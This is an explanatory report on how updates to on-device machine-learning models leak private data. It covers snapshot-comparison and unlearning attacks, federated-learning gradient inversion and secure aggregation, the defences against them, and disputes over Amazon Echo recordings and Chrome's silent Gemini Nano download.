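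relative score = Σ (new probability − old probability) ÷ old probability

For a phrase of two tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Whole phrase | | | 0.4 | 115 |

The second token contributes most of the plain score, and the first contributes most of the relative score because the old model gave it such a low probability. A phrase like "thank you" scores close to zero on both measures, since both models give it a high probability. Two models trained on identical data still differ slightly if their weights start from different random values, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that this noise affected the relative score less.

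The attacker builds phrases one token at a time, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ possible five-token phrases, far too many to score. The attacker scores every token, keeps the best, tries every possible next token after each of those, and again keeps the best. This search can miss a phrase that begins with common words, because the attacker may discard it before reaching its unusual words.

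### Recovering text from an update

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They then retrained it from scratch on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. The paper gives the size of the added text as 25,000 tokens in one place and about 430,000 in another. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the messages and never in the comments.

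Given the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two snapshots ranked this phrase second. A search that used only the new model did not rank it in the top 10,000, and it reached the top 100 only when the researchers supplied its first three words.

Without that first word, the search missed the phrase, even though the phrase's score would have ranked it eighth. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues think an attacker who knew the newsgroup's subject could easily guess the names of countries in the region. The search needed more starting words to find rarer phrases. It found "Israel allows freedom of religion", which appeared three times, only when given the first two words.

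An attacker with no hints can still learn what people were talking about. When the researchers added messages from a hockey newsgroup to the training data, the highest-scoring phrases included "National Hockey League champions". But some high-scoring phrases, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", appeared nowhere in the added messages. The model had combined fragments of different sentences, and an attacker could not easily tell these phrases from real quotations.

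The researchers also planted invented phrases in the training data. A phrase of five rare words scored 2.83 out of 5 when its words made up about one token in a million. Phrases that began with common words were harder to recover. Names and street addresses often contain rare words, so they are probably among the more exposed parts of a message.

### Reconstructing pictures

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, tried to recreate the pictures in an update from changes in a model's answers. Their attacker has black-box access, which means being able to run inputs through both versions and see the resulting probabilities, but not the weights. The attack has three steps:

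1. The attacker runs the same 100 pictures through both versions and subtracts the old probabilities from the new ones, or the reverse. With ten possible labels, this gives 1,000 numbers.
2. The attacker trains a practice model, called a shadow model, on similar pictures. They make 10,000 separately updated copies, each with known data, and record how the outputs change.
3. The attacker trains another network on these examples to work backwards from a change in the outputs to the data that caused it.

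When the update used a single picture, the attack identified its label 96% of the time for small colour photos and 68% for handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. The reconstructed digits resembled the originals in shape and slant. For colour photos, a random picture with the right label had about twice the reconstruction's error.

Reconstructing the pictures was harder when an update used 100 of them. Using the average picture for each label would have given an error 60% higher than the attack's for colour photos, but only 5.5% higher for digits. A reconstructed aeroplane had a blue background and a blurred shape in the middle, so the attack recovers the kind of scene more reliably than the details of a particular photo. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew the model's structure and had pictures from the same source, while the owner updated the model using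 only the new pictures. Salem and colleagues call this a simplified setting, and a manufacturer would be unlikely to release an update for one picture.

### Membership over several updates

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a given record was in the update. They trained their smallest model, which sorted pictures of clothing, on 1,000 pictures and updated it with 10 more. The best attack using only the new model was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the best attack using both the old and new models was right 79% of the time. With 320 pictures in the update, accuracy using both models fell to 70%.

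These attacks compared how far each model was from giving the correct label. The attacker had to decide how large a change counted as evidence. In the main tests, they set this threshold using a collection that contained the update records mixed with others, an assumption that is generous to the attacker. A threshold taken from a shadow model gave similar accuracy in most of the tests that compared the two.

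Abrupt changes in the data made the attack stronger. The researchers trained a model to tell animals from vehicles, then changed the examples from cats and aeroplanes to birds and cars. When they continued training on only the new data, the attack's accuracy was 56% for a slight shift and 69% for a complete one. This matters for edge devices because makers often update a model when it meets conditions the old version handles badly.

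With several updates, the attacker can also try to identify which one added a record. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a large image network. After two updates, the attacker's answer was completely correct 50.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After eight, the attacker's accuracy fell to 38.1%, but the margin over guessing grew, because guessing was right only 6.25% of the time.

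#### When a record entered and left

In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that infers when a record was added to the training data and when it was removed. They give the example of someone who asks an online service about an illness, recovers, and later asks for the queries to be deleted. Knowing when those queries were in the training data would reveal roughly when the person was ill.

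The attacker runs a record through every available snapshot and notes the model's confidence each time. In one example the researchers traced, confidence settled quickly after they added a record but kept fluctuating after they removed it. The attacker trains a small network on shadow models to recognise these patterns, then matches each addition with the next removal.

Fu and colleagues updated one of their target models, a compact image network called MobileNet, 60 times, adding and removing up to 1% of the data each time. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the attacker's claims that are correct with the share of true cases the attacker finds. The attack scored 74% to 79% at identifying the snapshots that included a record. An attacker who tested each snapshot separately scored 58% to 75%, so the gain was sometimes only 3 points. The new attack did much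 better at recovering whole periods of membership, scoring 67% to 70%, compared with 27% to 45% for separate tests.

Missing snapshots weakened the attack. On a language model with 70 million weights, the score for identifying snapshots fell from 90% to 73% when the attacker had half the versions, and to 48% with a quarter. An attacker who owns a device can avoid this problem by saving every update.

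Every test record had been in the training data at some point, so the results don't show how often the attack would label a record as training data when it had never been included. Someone falsely identified as a patient would care most about this error rate.

#### When a detail in a record changes

An update can also reveal a change in a record that stays in the training data. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, changed one person's marital status in a set of 50,000 census records and retrained a small network. Their attacker knew everything else about the person. When the change was from unmarried to married, the attacker inferred the new status correctly in 38% of trials with both versions of the model and 6% with only the new one. When the change was from married to separated, the attacker did better with only the new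 version, at 51% against 43% with both.

Rare values were the most exposed. In a model trained on loan records, the attacker identified a move from California to New York 6% of the time and a move to South Dakota 65% of the time. Only 0.2% of the records came from South Dakota. Hui and colleagues used the same random starting values before and after each change to the census data, and the attack succeeded less often when they used different ones.

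### Deleting data can expose it

European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which can require a company to retrain its models without that data. Anyone who kept the older model can then compare the two versions, as after an ordinary update, except that the older version is the one trained on the additional data.

Suppose the two-token phrase above came from a customer who asks the maker to delete her messages. The maker retrains the keyboard model without them, and the two probabilities fall from 0.101 to 0.001 and from 0.32 to 0.02. An attacker who treats the retrained model as the older snapshot gets the same scores as before, 0.4 and 115. The original model already carried a trace of the phrase, hidden among traces of its other training data, but removing the phrase makes that trace stand out when the attacker compares the two models.

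Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues note that the maker can't erase every copy of the old model at once, because some users are slow to update and others may have copied it. Hui and colleagues cite experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) that confirmed that deleted records are at risk. Keeping the data would still be worse in most cases, because it would influence every later version. Deletion protects the customer from anyone who has only the newer models.

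#### The data that remain

Deleting some people's records can also expose the people whose records stay. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (December 2025), Xue, Hu and colleagues compared image models before and after the removal of 5% of the training data. A model that has memorised a picture stays confident about it after retraining if the picture is still in the data. Its confidence tends to change more for pictures that were never in the data. A small change is therefore evidence that a picture was in the training data and still is.

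| Pictures and model | Older snapshot only | Newer snapshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photos, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Small colour photos, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| House numbers, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

Each percentage is the share of 1,000 pictures that the attack classified correctly. Half of the pictures came from the remaining training data. The attacker knew the model's structure and training method and had similar pictures to practise on.

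After the removal of one colour photo in 20, ResNet-18's accuracy on new photos fell from 81% to 67%, more than such a small deletion should normally cause. Part of the measured leak may therefore come from poor retraining. Poor retraining can't explain the whole effect, though, because the attack also worked on house numbers, where accuracy fell by less than one point.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sorts records into deleted, remaining and never used, based on the probability that the models from before and after the deletion assign to the correct label. This probability tends to be high in both models for remaining records, high and then lower for deleted ones, and lower in both for those never used. When the second model was fully retrained without the deleted records, the attack's F1 score across the three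 groups ranged from 59% to 93%, depending on the images, compared with 33% for guessing.

Fu and colleagues also report that the remaining records became easier to identify even with a single model. An older attack correctly identified 80% of the remaining colour photos as training records before the deletion and 91% or 93% afterwards (two tables in the paper disagree). These figures don't count false positives, so they would also have risen if the attack had labelled more photos of every kind as training records.

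### How close the experiments come to edge devices

Several of these studies used models small enough for real devices. The table lists the most relevant model from each.

| Study | Model | Where it could run | What the attacker had besides outputs from the snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues | Next-word model with up to about 8 million weights | Phone | Nothing, or the first words of a phrase |
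| Salem and colleagues | Image networks with two convolutional layers | Phone or camera | Similar data and the model's structure |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Clothing classifier with 7,850 weights | Small sensor | Records for setting a threshold |
| *Timing is Everything* | MobileNet, 4.2 million weights | Phone or camera | Data for shadow models |
| Hui and colleagues | Network with two layers of 256 neurons | Small sensor | The rest of the person's record |
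| Xue and colleagues | ResNet-18, about 11.7 million weights | Phone or car | Similar data and the training method |
| *Revisiting Privacy Leakage* | ResNet-18 | Phone or car | Data for shadow models |

The next-word model most resembles a real product, because Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues chose its dimensions to suit phones with limited resources. The clothing classifier would take less than 8 KB at 8 bits per weight, so even the keyword sensor could store both versions. But Jagielski and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 pictures. A maker with recordings from a million homes would have a much larger training set, so any one recording should normally have less effect on the model.

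All the researchers trained the snapshots themselves, mostly on public benchmark datasets, and none compared two updates from a commercial device. Most of the models also stored their weights at full precision, while manufacturers often quantise weights to 8 bits for small devices. *Timing is Everything* tested quantisation on its language model, and the attack's F1 score fell from 90% to 80% with 8-bit weights and to 63% with 4-bit weights. Quantisation therefore gives some protection as a side effect, but not enough to rely on.

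### Defences

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one record, and any group of possible models, O. The method guarantees that

P(training on D gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in O) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The training program provides this protection by capping each record's influence at every step and adding random noise.

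Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the data. If δ is negligible, the attacker's claim that it was has at most an e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) chance of being right. That is 52% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for an ε of 1 and 99% for an ε of 5. An ε of 5 therefore guarantees very little, though the noise may still defeat known attacks.

In experiments, differential privacy stopped most of the attacks but often made the models much less accurate. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a language model with an ε of 5, the score of a planted phrase fell from 3.94 to 0.00045. The share of next words the model predicted correctly also fell, from about 23% to 12%, and it mainly suggested the most common words. In tests by Xue and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell to between 51% and 53%, close to guessing, while the models' accuracy fell by 33% to 43%.

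The loss of accuracy isn't always so large. *Timing is Everything* used a total ε of 10 for all the updates. On the 70-million-weight language model, the attack's score fell from 91% to 17%, while accuracy on new text fell only from 43% to 38%. On a small image network, the same ε cut accuracy from 72% to 41%. A maker has to test the method on its own model to know which result to expect.

Updates make differential privacy harder to use. Each release uses up part of the total ε, so a maker that retrains monthly has to add more noise each time or accept a weaker guarantee. The guarantee covers a single record, so if each sentence is a record, ε is 50 times as large for a person who contributed 50 sentences. Protecting all the new data at once would make the update useless, because the new model could hardly differ from the old one.

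Some makers may choose a large ε because known attacks usually reveal much less than the guarantee allows. Jagielski and colleagues found a smaller gap for updates. When the owner trained further on only the new data, with moderate values of ε, the leakage they could demonstrate was within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the theoretical limit, compared with the usual factor of 5 to 10 for single models.

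#### Showing less of the output

A manufacturer can have the device show only the predicted label and hide the probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues proved that an attacker who learns only whether each answer is right or wrong gains nothing from having the older model. The proof assumes that the older model does equally well on the records used in the update and on other new records, and that the newer model does better on the records used in the update.

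In *Timing is Everything*, however, hiding the probabilities lowered the attack's score on the language model only from 91% to 88%. The two results are compatible because that model gave the correct answer for 99% of its training records and 43% of new ones, so a correct answer alone was strong evidence that a record had been in the training data. Hiding probabilities helps more when a model is about equally accurate on both.

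A keyboard has to show several suggestions, so it can't hide all of its model's predictions. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that limiting the newer model's output to the few most likely words made the recovered phrases less specific to the private data. They suggest enforcing this limit on the device with a trusted execution environment.

These restrictions do little against an attacker who has the model file, which is often easy to copy from a phone, because they can run the model on their own computer and read every probability. The same problem affects dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network. Both papers by Fu and colleagues found that dropout offered the best balance between privacy and accuracy. But *Timing is Everything* kept it on while the model answered queries, and someone with the file could disable dropout at that stage. The benefit from using it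 during training would remain.

All of these experiments used only the models' outputs, so an attacker who has the weights might do better than any of them. *Timing is Everything* leaves attacks that use the weights to future work.

#### Larger updates

The evidence is mixed on whether larger batches hide each person's data. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, larger updates made individual records harder to identify. Training on all the data, old and new, was generally safer for small updates, while training on only the new data was generally safer for large ones. The update size at which this changed depended on the data.

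Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added public text to the private messages. When they retrained the model from scratch, the extra text made almost no difference to how exposed the messages were, even when there was as much of it as original training data. When they instead continued training the old model, the extra text reduced the exposure of phrases that appeared word for word in the messages. The score of the most exposed phrase fell from 277 to 118, which was still higher than its score of 92 after retraining from scratch.

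*Timing is Everything* found that the attack became more successful as the share of data added and removed in each update rose from 0.1% to 10%. The researchers attribute this to larger updates changing the model more and leaving longer-lasting traces. They studied a different question from Jagielski and colleagues, following each record over 80 versions instead of looking for it in a single update. A maker that releases many versions therefore can't assume that larger updates will protect people.

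The order of training may matter more than the size of the batch. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues continued training a model on data that included a planted phrase, then trained it again on public data and released only the final version. The phrase's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. This protection is in the weights, so it works even against someone who has the model file, unlike limits on outputs. They tested it on only one planted phrase at two frequencies, too little to show that it would protect real messages.

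## What devices send back so that models can be updated

Before retraining a model, its maker needs to know how the current version performs in use, and much of that information comes from the devices. Some makers collect raw samples, some collect statistics, and others have the devices do part of the training and return only changes to the model's weights. Even a device that contributes nothing to training reveals some information whenever it checks for an update.

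### Checking for an update

When a device requests an update, it sends its product name and installed version so that the maker's server can choose the right file. The request also carries the device's network address, which gives a rough location, and often a serial number or other identifier. A phone that checks daily creates 365 dated entries a year, enough to suggest when its owner was at home, at work or abroad.

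The server does not need the identifier, even for a staged release. Each device can draw a random number from 1 to 100 and install the update early if the number is 5 or less, so the maker needs no list of devices.

If a device's update request is unencrypted, anyone on the network path can read it. *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (2022) notes that some devices report their firmware version over plain HTTP. An attacker who sees the version knows which published flaws the device still has.

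On Android phones, the data may also go to companies the owner has never heard of. In *Trouble Over-The-Air*, Blázquez, Pastrana and colleagues found that third parties had developed 43% of the 2,013 pre-installed update apps they analysed. Some apps could send precise location together with unique hardware identifiers, and 10% contained social-network, advertising or tracking code. These findings come from the apps' code, so they show what the apps can do but not how often they do it.

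The mobile-security company Quokka examined network traffic from phones whose update software came from Shanghai Adups Technology. The phones regularly sent information about the user and the device without consent, and some versions of the software also sent the phone's precise location.

### Raw samples

A raw sample shows engineers exactly what the model got wrong. *Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape* (Szydlo and Nagy, 2023) describes a way to collect a few such samples using software from AVSystem, the device-management company where Nagy works. The demonstration used the Thingy:91, a sensor kit with a mobile-network connection. One model on the device recognised three patterns of movement, and another gave each short stretch of data an anomaly score, which measures how far the data differ from the training examples. The device keeps the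 highest-scoring stretch from a set period, such as a day, and makes it available to the server.

Szydlo and Nagy then moved the sensor up and down, a movement the training data had not included. The number of anomalies rose, and a plot of the stored sample showed rapid changes in vertical acceleration. They recorded more examples of the movement in the laboratory and trained a new model with a fourth pattern, ready to send over the air.

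They advise engineers to use the collected samples only to learn what the model lacks, not to train on them. This keeps the samples out of the next model, so nobody can recover them by comparing snapshots of the model. The maker's engineers can still see each sample, as can anyone who breaks into the server.

Having a device send back its most unusual data from each day helps engineers but is bad for privacy. A movement sensor might send a record of being dropped, while a keyword sensor built the same way might send audio of a scream or an argument.

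### Performance reports

In the same AVSystem design, the device can send results without the sensor data used to produce them. It reports its model's name and version, how often it detected each pattern, and how many anomalies it found. It can also send the scores from every inference, though this uses much more data.

These reports reveal less about the owner than recordings would, but they still reveal something. Hourly counts from a keyword sensor would show when someone was at home. Szydlo and Nagy note that many anomalies can mean that a device is breaking down or that someone is misusing it, so a maker could cite the reports when refusing a warranty claim. The maker can see all the reports, and the design also lets other companies' applications read the results through the server.

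Reports on the update process itself are less personal. *Secure Reporting of Update Status* (Moran and Birkholz, 2025) defines the format of the reports that SUIT devices can send about an update. The IETF approved the format in December 2025, after one reviewer asked whether failure reports should require the user's consent. It was still awaiting publication in May 2026, when the latest draft appeared (Moran and Birkholz, 2026, *Secure Reporting of SUIT Update Status*).

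A maker often needs only totals, not each device's report. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes federated analytics, Google's method for getting these totals. Each device does its own calculation, and Google's engineers see only the combined result. Google has used the method in health studies, and Apple has used it to identify popular scenes in Apple Photos.

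### Federated learning

In federated learning, the server sends the current model to a group of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, applies the average to the model and begins another round.

Daly and colleagues, all at Google, report that the company has used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, keyword spotting in voice assistants and text selection on Android. A phone takes part only when it is idle, has enough power and is on a network without data charges, so taking part suggests that the owner isn't using the phone and may be asleep. In 2024 the practical limit on model size was about 10 to 20 million weights, far more than the keyword sensor could hold.

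The recordings and messages stay on the device, but a weight change can contain enough information to reconstruct them.

#### Recovering an example by division

Suppose a neuron in the first layer receives two numbers, the loudness of a sound in a low and a high frequency band. It calculates

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and b is a constant called the bias. Training uses gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if a value changed slightly. Let c be the gradient for z. By the chain rule of calculus, the other gradients are

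- c × x₁ for w₁
- c × x₂ for w₂
- c for b

If the inputs are 2 and 3 and c is 0.5, the weight gradients are 1.0 and 1.5 and the bias gradient is 0.5. Anyone who sees these three numbers can divide the first two by the third and get 2 and 3, the original sound. If the device instead sends the changes to the weights and bias after one training step, the same division still recovers the inputs, because each change is its gradient multiplied by the same constant.

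Training on a batch, meaning several examples at once, adds their gradients together. Suppose the batch also contains a sound with loudness values 4 and 1, for which c is 0.25. The summed weight gradients are 2.0 and 1.75, and the summed bias gradient is 0.75. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives about 2.67 and 2.33, which matches neither sound.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to separate such mixtures. In many networks, a neuron whose z is negative outputs zero and contributes no gradient, so some neurons respond to only one example in the batch. The server recovers that example by division, uses its own copy of the model to calculate what the example added to every other neuron's gradient, and subtracts that amount. This can leave another neuron's gradient with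 only one example in it, which the server can then recover the same way. In the mixture above, subtracting the first sound leaves 1.0, 0.25 and 0.25, and dividing by 0.25 gives 4 and 1.

#### How much an honest server could recover

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The server followed the protocol and only examined what it received. The table shows the share of each batch that the server recovered exactly.

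| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Smartphone motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A dishonest server that altered the first layer's biases did much better, recovering 98% of the photos in a batch of 300. The attack finds unusual examples first, so people whose data differ from everyone else's are the most exposed.

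These results depend on conditions that many real systems do not meet:

- The first layer must be fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the whole input. Many image and sound models instead begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights to one small area after another.
- Each device must send the result of a single training step. Real systems usually train for several steps before sending anything, and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that this makes reconstruction significantly harder.
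- The honest-server tests used random weights, as at the start of training. A maker improving an existing product would send out a trained model, on which the attack might do better or worse.

Hiding the batch size probably wouldn't help. An attacker can typically work it out from the gradients of a fully connected layer if nobody has added noise, according to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026).

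*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested a different attack on more modern image models. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the gradients it produces match those from the device. The tests favoured the attacker, who knew the correct label and had to reconstruct only one picture at a time. Even so, the attack failed on all three object detectors in normal training, including YOLOv8-nano, a model small enough for many cameras. Of five recent image classifiers, the attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T.

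Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, so the company benefits from reassuring results. But the researchers describe a serious effort to make the attack succeed, and they limit their conclusion to images and honest servers. The two studies' results are compatible because the networks tested were very different. An object detector on a camera seems fairly safe from an honest server, while a small, fully connected network for motion data may not be.

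Uncertainty about this risk has already affected one project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might expose patient information, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator now views federated learning more favourably, provided that organisations assess the risks.

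### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of many devices' weight changes without seeing any individual device's changes. In one common method, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number. One device adds the number to its change, and the other subtracts it.

Suppose phones A, B and C compute changes of 3, 5 and 1 to a weight. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 8.

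| Phone | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 40 + 17 | 60 |
| B | 5 − 40 + 8 | −27 |
| C | 1 − 17 − 8 | −24 |
| Sum | 3 + 5 + 1 | 9 |

The random numbers cancel in the sum. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that the number a single phone sends reveals nothing, and add steps to handle phones that disconnect. Daly and colleagues report that Google's version works with thousands of devices and millions of weights per round.

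The sum can still reveal individual examples. If each device takes one training step, the sum is equivalent to the gradient from one large batch containing everyone's examples, which makes reconstruction much harder. In the experiment by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, the honest server recovered 0.7% of the photos in a batch of 1,024, or about seven.

#### What a dishonest server can do

The bigger weakness is that the server's operator usually chooses which devices take part and what model they receive. An operator could fill a round with 999 fake devices and one real phone, then subtract the fake contributions from the sum, leaving only the phone's. Daly and colleagues call defending against this an open problem.

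The operator could also send different models to different devices. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes how a server can give every device except the target a model that produces no weight changes. The sum then contains only the target's change. Devices could prevent this by checking that they all received the same model, for instance by comparing its hash with an entry in a public log.

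That check would not stop a server from sending everyone the same model, rigged so that each person's data affect different weights. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing the sum for a weight only if enough honest devices changed it, but the server then learns which weights each device changed.

Differential privacy also limits what the finished model reveals. Google has used it to train more than thirty Gboard models, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69, but the guarantee holds only if Google's server adds the noise.

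#### Moving the work into trusted hardware

Google's newer approach, introduced in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), lets outsiders check what the server does. A phone encrypts its upload so that only approved programs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can read it. The programs' source code is public, and the phone verifies that the server is running the approved versions before uploading anything.

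With this design, training can move to the server, which would allow much larger models. The phone would then upload encrypted data instead of weight changes, so the claim "your data never leave your device" would no longer be true. Privacy would depend on the hardware and the approved programs, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that hardware flaws could expose private data.

The server's operator still controls what goes into the TEE. *DIST-FL* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can manipulate the choice of devices, return the TEE to an earlier state and repeat a calculation. If the operator could add up the same contributions twice, leaving one person out the second time, the difference between the two totals would be that person's contribution.

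### False contributions from devices

Devices can also send back false changes. As Tsiatsikas and colleagues explain, the server combines the devices' changes into one model and sends it to all of them. A false change can therefore reach people who never had contact with the attacker. The maker signs the resulting model as usual, so every device accepts it.

If the server takes a plain average of the contributions, an attacker can shift the model with just one device. For example, if 1,000 phones take part, one phone can shift a weight by 0.5 by sending a change of 500. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each contribution. With a limit of 0.02 per weight, one phone can shift the average by at most 0.00002 per round, so the attacker would need thousands of rounds or many more phones. *SecureAFL* (2026) combines such a limit with discarding suspicious contributions and using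 the median instead of the average, so a few extreme values have little effect.

These defences conflict with secure aggregation. A server that receives only the sum cannot find the median or identify the phone that sent 500, a problem that *CQSA* (2026) also points out. A TEE could resolve the conflict by checking each contribution before adding it to the sum, without showing any of them to the operator.

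It is unclear how serious the threat is in practice. Valadi and colleagues cite work in which a small fraction of dishonest devices corrupted the shared model, but also a re-evaluation in which several well-known attacks did much less damage under realistic conditions. A backdoor would be harder to notice than a general loss of accuracy.

An attacker could also falsify performance reports. During a staged release, crash reports from a few hundred fake devices might lead the maker to withdraw a good update, including one that fixes a security flaw. If each device had to sign its reports with its own key, attackers could send false reports only from devices they control.

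### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a download but not its time, approximate size or destination. If a maker releases a 700 KB model and a camera downloads about 700 KB from the maker's server that evening, an observer can guess that the camera now has the new version. A neighbouring camera with no such download probably still has the old version and its flaws. Delta updates could reveal more, because the patch's size depends on the device's previous version.

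There is little evidence that an observer can reliably identify updates from encrypted traffic. *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* warns that an observer cannot confirm that a large encrypted burst is an update or read the version from it. An observer who bought the same camera as the target could record its downloads for comparison, which should make guesses about the target's traffic more reliable.

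Federated learning traffic can reveal the type of model being trained. *FLARE* (2025) used patterns in encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish types of neural network, such as those designed for images and those designed for sequences. *FLINT* (2026) attempted something similar with the radio signals of 5G phones. Simple traffic statistics were not enough to tell modern types of model apart, so it used more detailed radio-level data. Knowing the type of model helps with attacks that require the model's structure, though it does not itself expose anyone's data.

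A maker can hide the size of an update by padding it with meaningless data. In a 2021 discussion about packages for the Linux system Debian, one participant estimated that hiding all size information would require padding to something like 1 MB. The extra data would matter little to a phone, but a battery-powered sensor would have to receive about 43% more data for a 700 KB update and 100 times as much for a 10 KB patch, which would cancel the benefit of sending a patch.

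## Notice, consent and control over updates

A device's owner may not want an update even if it comes from the real maker, passes every check and works as intended. Some unwanted updates add a model, as when Google put SafetyCore on Android phones without asking. Others use an existing sensor for a new purpose. Suppose someone buys a doorbell camera that detects parcels, and an update later adds a model that recognises faces. The camera now identifies neighbours, who can't accept or refuse the update because the camera isn't theirs. An update can also move processing from the device to the maker's servers, sending them data that used to stay in the home.

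### The Echo setting that Amazon removed

Some of Amazon's Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. In March 2025 Amazon emailed the customers who used it to say that the setting would stop working on 28 March and that recordings of their requests would go to Amazon's servers from then on.

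Amazon explained that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa, its voice assistant, and that these features rely on its cloud's computing power. It also said it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers use most. The setting had worked only on three Echo models, in the United States and in English.

The explanation is only partly convincing. A large language model won't fit on a smart speaker, but the old setting already sent the text of each request to the cloud, where a language model could have used it. Amazon may want the audio for other reasons, such as recognising who is speaking. Supporting a second way of handling speech for a few customers also costs money.

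Amazon moved these customers to a setting called "Don't save recordings", under which it deletes each recording after processing it. Before the change, they did not have to trust Amazon with the audio, but now their privacy depends on Amazon deleting it as promised. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that included keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long.

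### Chrome's 4 GB model

The best-documented dispute over a model users didn't request concerns Google's Chrome browser on desktop and laptop computers, not embedded devices. Chrome can download Gemini Nano, a language model of about 4 GB that runs on the computer itself and powers features such as writing help and scam detection.

#### A test with nobody at the keyboard

Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes about privacy, published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on That Privacy Guy on 4 May 2026. On 23 April, he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated survey of 100 websites. A program opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on, without anyone touching the keyboard or mouse.

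Six days later Hanff noticed that the profile contained 4 GB of model weights. Hanff reconstructed what had happened from the Mac operating system's own log of file changes, which Chrome can't edit. Chrome created a folder for the model at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moved the finished file into place at 16:53:22, less than 15 minutes later. During the same few minutes it also unpacked an update to its list of revoked security certificates. The urgent security update and the large optional model had arrived in the same way, without notice.

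Chrome's own records matched the log. They also showed that Chrome had measured the computer's graphics memory to decide whether it could run the model.

Hanff concludes that Google pushed the model to the computer through a setting named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, which was on in the new profile. A web page that Hanff's program loaded in that profile may have started the download instead. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the first download normally starts when a page asks Chrome to use one of its AI functions. In a fresh profile with scam detection active, a page can sometimes start the download just by checking whether the model is available. Neither trigger requires a decision by the computer's owner.

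Hanff relied on other people's reports for the claim that Chrome downloads the file again after a user deletes it. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* later reported the same behavior on a Mac, where the file came back several minutes after the reporter deleted the folder. A second Mac and a colleague's laptop did not have the file at first, but it appeared on the reporter's own laptop shortly after a Chrome update.

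Every new version of the model is a full download, because Google considers delta updates too slow to compute for files this large. On a capped mobile connection, a single version could use up much of a month's data allowance. Hanff estimates that one download emits 0.06 kg of carbon dioxide, which comes to 6,000 tonnes for 100 million computers or 60,000 tonnes for a billion. Google has not published how many computers receive the model, so the total could be well outside that range.

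#### Google's reply

Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when the computer runs low on resources. In February 2026, Google began adding a Chrome setting that lets users remove the model and stop further downloads. Hanff's article missed this setting. *Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash* (Shah, 2026) reports that Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, also defended on-device AI as vital to security.

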